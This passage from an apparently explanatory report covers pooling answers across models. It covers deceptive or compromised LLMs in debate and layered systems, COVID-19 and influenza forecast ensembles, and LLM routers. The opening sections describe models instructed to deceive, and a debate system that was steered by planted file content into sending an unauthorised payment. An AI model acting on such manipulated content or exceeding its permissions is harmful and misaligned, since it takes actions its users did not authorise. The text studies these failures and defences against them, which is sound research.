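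*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with debates among five copies of GPT-4o. Another copy read the debaters' final answers and evidence, then chose the system's answer. The researchers instructed one to three of the debaters to argue for wrong answers. The table shows how many questions the system got wrong with these debaters but right without them.

| Compromised models | All argue for the same wrong answer | Each picks its own wrong answer |
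|---|---|---|
| One of five | 14.8% | 7.6% |
| Two of five | 17.0% | 11.3% |
| Three of five | 28.3% | 11.3% |

Each figure is based on only 53 or 54 questions. A single compromised model has no other model to coordinate with, so the difference between the two figures for one model is probably mostly chance. Coordination among three models made a larger difference, much as colluding human annotators do more harm than careless ones.

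When three of five models agree on a wrong answer, a majority vote is always wrong. The debate system was wrong on only 28% of these questions because the deciding model weighed the evidence instead of counting answers. In one case, three models had received false documents and named the wrong person, but the deciding model chose the other two models' answer. The error rate fell to 6.9% with GPT-5 in all roles and to 3.3%, or two of 61 questions, with GPT-6 Astra. An earlier study by Amayuelas and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, found that one hostile participant among three lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points. Stronger models seem to be much harder to persuade to abandon a right answer.

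In the tests with GPT-4o, at most 3.3% of the honest models that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. This figure may understate the influence of the compromised models. In one example, two honest models first answered "Avatar" but called the question inconclusive and ambiguous after the debate, and the decider chose the compromised models' answer, "Endgame". Relying on a decider also concentrates the risk in one model, and compromising that model made every answer wrong.

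Debate did more harm when the models could act. In tasks with files, email and payments, manipulated content led to unauthorised actions 1.2 to 3 times as often in a debate as with a single model. One task called only for an address update. A single model opened a file it should not have read but took no further action. In the debate, two of the five models at first recommended a payment mentioned in that file. After reading each other's answers, all five recommended it, and the system sent the money.

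Some systems pass answers through layers instead of rounds. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) studied a design with seven models. Three answer the question, three more read those answers and write their own, and a final model combines them. The researchers then made one model in the second layer deceptive. The table shows the system's accuracy on reading questions and how often its chat answers beat those from a version of GPT-4.

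| Task | Final model alone | Seven honest models | One deceptive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, each model sees the whole passage | 46.2% | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| Reading, passage divided among the models | 37.9% | 92.8% | 44.3% |
| Chat | 38.1% | 49.2% | 37.9% |

The fall to 44.3% is the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. In that test, the final model did not have the passage, and no other model could check the deceptive model's part of it. When every model had the whole passage, one deceptive model lowered the score by about 10 points. In both reading tests, the honest models had the right answer and could only argue for it, so a vote among the three models in the second layer would have been correct despite one deceptive model. The final model instead had to choose the sound argument, and it often chose the wrong one.

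False answers also spread through honest models. When the whole passage was available, three deceptive models in the first layer lowered accuracy to 23%, even though every model in the second layer was honest. Three deceptive models in the second layer lowered it only to 64%, because true answers from the first layer made their deception less effective.

Wolf and colleagues tried several defences on the worst case. In one, the final model answers repeatedly, each time from a different subset of the second layer's answers, and a majority vote decides the result. This raised accuracy only to 61%. Three answers form seven subsets, and the deceptive answer is in four of them, so most votes come from runs that included it. A simpler defence sorts the three answers into two groups by meaning and discards the smaller group. It raised accuracy to 82% and restored the full win rate in chat. Like a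 median, it would fail if two of the three answers were deceptive and similar, because it would discard the honest one.

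## Records of forecast pools in use, and weights learned from the past

The members of a pool in real use fail in ways that no researcher planned. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub is a well-documented example. In April 2020 it began collecting weekly forecasts from university, company and government teams and pooling them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) describes two problems with the submitted forecasts. Some were wildly wrong because of software errors, mistaken assumptions or odd data. On February 15, 2021, for example, Ohio's data showed a large spike in deaths from earlier dates, and the teams' forecasts for the state differed by orders of magnitude. The teams' relative accuracy was also unstable, and some teams went from among the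 best to among the worst within a few weeks.

### Pooling and scoring probability forecasts

Teams submitted their forecasts as quantiles. A 97.5% quantile of 400 deaths, for example, means the team put the chance of at most 400 deaths at 97.5%. The hub asked for 23 quantiles for deaths and 7 for cases, one to four weeks ahead. It pooled the forecasts separately at each quantile.

Suppose five teams give 50% quantiles of 400, 450, 500, 550 and 50,000 deaths. Their mean is 10,380 and their median is 500. A weighted median is the smallest value at which the teams forecasting that value or less hold at least half of the total weight. If the outlying team has 30% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the weighted median is still 500. If the outlying team has 60%, it is 50,000. Whether a weighted median breaks down therefore depends on how much weight the faulty members hold, and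 one heavily weighted team can be enough to break it.

The hub scored forecasts by the weighted interval score, where lower is better. For a quantile q with probability τ and a true count y, the penalty is

2 × (I − τ) × (q − y)

where I is 1 if y is at most q and 0 otherwise. The score is the average penalty over all quantiles. The table compares two invented forecasts that have the same 50% quantile but different 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles.

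| Forecast (2.5%, 50% and 97.5% quantiles) | Score if 250 people die | Score if 600 people die |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 100, 200, 400 | 21.7 | 271.7 |
| Wide: 50, 200, 1,000 | 32.5 | 149.2 |

The narrow forecast scores better when the count falls inside its range and much worse when it does not. The hub used a relative score to compare teams that forecast different weeks and places. A simple baseline scores 1, and lower scores are better. The baseline assumes that next week's count will equal this week's and adds uncertainty.

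### From the mean to the median

In July 2020, the hub switched from the mean of all forecasts to the median. Ray and colleagues found that the two scored about the same in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly when one team submitted an extreme forecast. In most comparisons, the median scored better both on average and in the worst case.

### Weights that follow past scores

The researchers also tried giving more weight to teams with good records. Each week they took the ten teams with the best (lowest) relative scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted each in proportion to e^(−θr), where r is the team's relative score. With θ = 0, all ten teams count equally. With θ = 5, three teams scoring 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would get 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight, and with θ = 20 the best of the three would get 98%. Each week they set θ to the value that would have given the pool its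 best score over the same 12 weeks.

During development, up to April 2021, trained weights beat equal weights for both cases and deaths. The researchers then fixed the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 3, 2021 to March 14, 2022. The weighted median beat the equally weighted one for deaths in nearly every week, but was worse on average for cases. The hub adopted trained weights for its official death forecasts in November 2021 and kept equal weights for cases.

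Ray and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the information available to the teams. Deaths follow cases, so the best models of deaths could use recent case counts to predict when the trend would change. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the models with the best recent records on cases often just extended the current trend. Giving them more weight made the pool overshoot further at peaks.

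The Delta and Omicron variant waves show how this happened. LNQ-ens1, which had a strong record on cases, stopped submitting in June 2021, and much of its weight passed to Karlen-pypm. In July, Karlen-pypm was the only model to predict the Delta wave's rapid growth, and it had the best score by far. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and a few weeks later it had the worst score, just after its weight had risen. In January 2022, another model, JHUAPL-Bucky, captured the rise of the Omicron wave and then overshot near the peak. In hindsight, the best weights would have favoured each model at the start of its wave and dropped it before the peak.

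That month the researchers reran the earlier weeks with different limits on any one team's weight. For cases, limits of about 20% to 30% greatly improved the average score, mostly around peaks. For deaths, a limit of 30% or more made little difference because the weights had rarely concentrated on one team. The hub then adopted a 30% limit. The evidence for this change is weaker than that for trained weights on deaths, because the researchers chose the limit after seeing the failures it was meant to prevent.

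### The pool at sudden turns

Capping the weights cannot help a pool in which almost nobody predicts a new wave. Ray and colleagues report that at most two teams accurately predicted the growth in cases at the start of new waves. Two such forecasts have little effect on a median, just as two forecasts caused by software errors would. Removing outliers beforehand would not solve this, because correct forecasts of exponential growth looked much like earlier ones that had proved false.

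*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts. As cases rose in winter 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, intervals that should have contained 95% of the reported counts contained fewer than half. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, the pool had its worst score to date, and in most places the reported count fell outside the 95% interval even for forecasts one week ahead.

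The pool still beat the baseline in growing, peaking, falling and quiet phases, and LNQ-ens1 was the only team that did better overall. But LNQ-ens1 forecast only about two thirds of the period and stopped before the Delta wave, so we can't tell whether it would have forecast the hardest months better than the pool.

Part of the overconfidence comes from pooling each quantile separately. Suppose one team expects between 100 and 200 deaths and another expects between 900 and 1,000. Averaging their quantiles gives a range of 500 to 600, which is as narrow as each team's own range and contains no value that either team expects. Sampling from each forecast half the time would give a range of about 100 to 1,000, so the teams' disagreement would show up as uncertainty. Ray and colleagues point out that such a mixture would be more sensitive to extreme forecasts, so they would need to be screened.

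Pools do predict some turning points. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* reports that in later Omicron waves its pool correctly predicted a rise while cases were still falling, although Australia's first Omicron peak came one to two weeks earlier than the pool had predicted.

### Europe and influenza

A European hub made the same change a year after the American one. As Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, it used a mean from March 2021 but switched to a median in July because a few anomalous forecasts had made the pool's uncertainty extremely wide. They later compared four pooling rules on a year of forecasts for 32 countries. In this comparison, a model's weight was inversely proportional to its relative score. The table gives scores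 relative to the baseline.

| | Equal mean | Weighted mean | Equal median | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases, 1 week ahead | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cases, 4 weeks ahead | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Deaths, 1 week ahead | 1.81 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Deaths, 4 weeks ahead | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Weighting fixed the mean's poor forecasts of deaths one week ahead, which were much worse than the baseline when the models were weighted equally. It did not improve the median, and made it worse at four weeks. The hub's actual pool scored better than 83% of the individual models' results for cases and 91% for deaths. But over all four weeks, it beat every model in only 3 of the 32 countries for cases and 8 for deaths.

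Ray and colleagues also applied their trained weights to the European forecasts, but the weighted forecasts did worse than the equally weighted median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European models covered only a few countries, so choosing the ten best models left some countries with only a handful of forecasts to pool. This problem did not show up in the American data because nearly all models there covered every state.

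According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, the CDC's pooled forecast of influenza hospital admissions ranked second for accuracy in the first season and fifth in the second, and it performed worse when admissions changed quickly. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza*, tested whether trained weights would have improved it. They capped each team's weight at 30% and set the weights using the last two, four or six weeks. The table shows scores for national forecasts relative to the equally weighted median, which scores 1.

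| Trained pool | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
| Mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

In each of the three seasons, at least one trained pool beat equal weights, but no single trained pool did so in all three. The best rule in 2024–25, a mean trained on two weeks, had been more than twice as bad as equal weights in 2022–23. The 2024–25 season had several peaks and rapid changes, which may have favoured short training windows.

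The evidence for training is stronger in state forecasts, where both two-week rules beat equal weights in all three seasons, by 2% to 13%. Frutos and colleagues still prefer the equally weighted median until more seasons confirm a pattern. Training is also harder in practice, because the set of models changes every year and the weights have to be relearned during the season.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

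A simple case shows how little there often is to gain. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with variances of 1 and 1.5. If the better one gets weight w, the variance of the pooled error is

w² + 1.5(1 − w)²

The best weight is 0.6, which gives a variance of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, so knowing the best weight exactly would lower the variance by only 4%.

In practice the weight has to be estimated from past errors, and a weight that is off by δ raises the variance by 2.5δ². A typical mistake of 0.1 therefore cancels the whole gain. With 12 past errors from each forecaster, and normally distributed errors, the typical mistake is about 0.14, so the fitted weights would on average do worse than equal ones. Breaking even takes about 23 past errors from each. The hub had forecasts for 50 states every week, but a wave tends to produce similar errors in many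 states at once, so these count for much less than 50 separate tests.

More data does not help if the ranking changes. If the forecaster with the weight of 0.6 becomes the worse of the two, the variance rises to 0.700, which is 0.075 higher than with equal weights. This increase is three times the reduction when the ranking holds, so the weights lower the variance on average only if the ranking persists more than 75% of the time. With a more cautious weight of 0.55, the threshold falls to 62.5%, which is a reason to limit weights as the hub did.

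The same arithmetic explains why weights worked for forecasts of American deaths. The more the forecasters differ in skill, the further the best weight is from one half and the more weighting improves on an equal average. A few of the death models stayed good for months. Weights inferred only from agreement among members, such as Dawid-Skene weights, don't require known outcomes, but they still assume that each member's reliability carries over to the next items.

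### What a field record adds to experiments

The hub's teams submitted their forecasts before anyone knew the outcome, so the hub's record shows when accuracy fails in practice. Case forecasts were least reliable when counts were changing fastest, a pattern that experiments with planted faults can't show. Lopez and colleagues say the forecasts would have been most useful at those times.

The stored forecasts also let researchers replay the same weeks under other pooling rules. Ray and colleagues warn that such replays must use the data as they stood at the time. Weights fitted to data corrected later would have an advantage no real pool could have had.

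The pandemic record contains only a few large waves, and teams joined, left and changed their methods. Lopez and colleagues could not determine whether LNQ-ens1 did well because of its data, its component models or the weights that its team adjusted by hand each week. An experiment can change one of these and keep the rest fixed. It can also withhold a whole type of input from training and measure the effect, as researchers have recently done with language-model routers.

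### Routers on unseen tasks

A router learns from past results which language model to use for each query, so in effect it gives one model all the weight. Chen found that routers gain little even on familiar kinds of questions. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared ten methods on 21 datasets and found that most performed about equally well. Several, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

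Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested how routers perform on tasks missing from their training data. They used RouterBench and SPROUT, which combine seven and six existing tests respectively. They left out each test in turn, trained routers on the others, and scored them on the missing one. The score was answer quality minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

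One common router finds the 100 training questions closest in meaning to a new question and picks the model that did best on them. When the training data includes the test that the new question comes from, more than 95% of those 100 questions come from that test. When it doesn't, about 80% come from a single other test, which is rarely the one that best predicts which model to use. The table shows the resulting scores.

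| Method | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model, chosen on the training tests | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 neighbours by meaning | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| 100 neighbours by meaning, with the same answer format | 0.6974 | 0.7584 |
| 100 neighbours by a language model's internal state | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |
| Weighted average of whole tests, by internal state | 0.7157 | 0.7767 |

The neighbours chosen by meaning often had a different answer format from the question, such as multiple choice instead of free text. Neighbours chosen by comparing a small language model's internal state after it read each question had the right format far more often. Requiring neighbours to have the same format as the question recovered most of the improvement on RouterBench but only a little of it on SPROUT, so format explains only part of the improvement.

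These routers saved money without making the answers more accurate. When Torti and colleagues set the cost penalty to zero, no router beat the best single model on unseen tests. To beat it, a router would have to recognise questions that the best model gets wrong and a weaker model gets right. On RouterBench, most of the improvement came from better predictions of what each model would cost.

Two other studies report gains in accuracy on unseen tasks, but in both, the new tasks closely resembled tasks in the training data. In *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a router called BaRP that learns only from the result of the model it picks, as a router in use would have to. On three unseen tasks it averaged 66.1%, compared with 64.5% for always using the largest model and 52.5% and 44.6% for two earlier routers. BaRP beat the largest model only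 on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions similar to one in its training data, and did slightly worse on the other two tasks. Over all the tasks, seen and unseen, it cost about a seventh as much as the largest model.

*Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) compared routers with an equal vote of seven small models. On three unseen tests, the vote averaged 43.0%, the best single model 44.0%, and the two best earlier routers 45.9% and 46.6%. Picking the best single model separately for each test would have given 46.4%, about the same as those two routers. The routers could probably have learned which model suited which test from their training, which included other tests of mathematics, programming and Chinese-language subjects. A new method in which the models exchange internal states while answering reached 47.9%.

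Accuracy seems to depend heavily on how far the new questions are from the training data. *LLM Router* (2026) trained a router on science and technology questions and tested it on humanities and social-science questions from the same collection, and the router's accuracy fell by only 0.74 points. It fell by 11.43 points when the researchers removed all the questions of *Humanity's Last Exam* from training and tested the router on them.

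Some routers do little better than guessing even on familiar subjects. *Towards Fair and Comprehensive Evaluation of Routers in Collaborative LLM Systems* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports how well routers predict whether a small model can answer a question or a larger one is needed. On a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect prediction 100, six existing methods scored 49 to 59 on familiar subjects and 49 to 55 on unseen ones. A router that reads the small model's internal states scored 68.7 on familiar subjects and 65.5 on unseen ones. However, it only had to predict one model's chance of success, which is easier than ranking a dozen models, and its training covered several subjects. Anyone planning to use a router can test it in a similar way by leaving one type of question out of training, then comparing the router with the best single model on that type.
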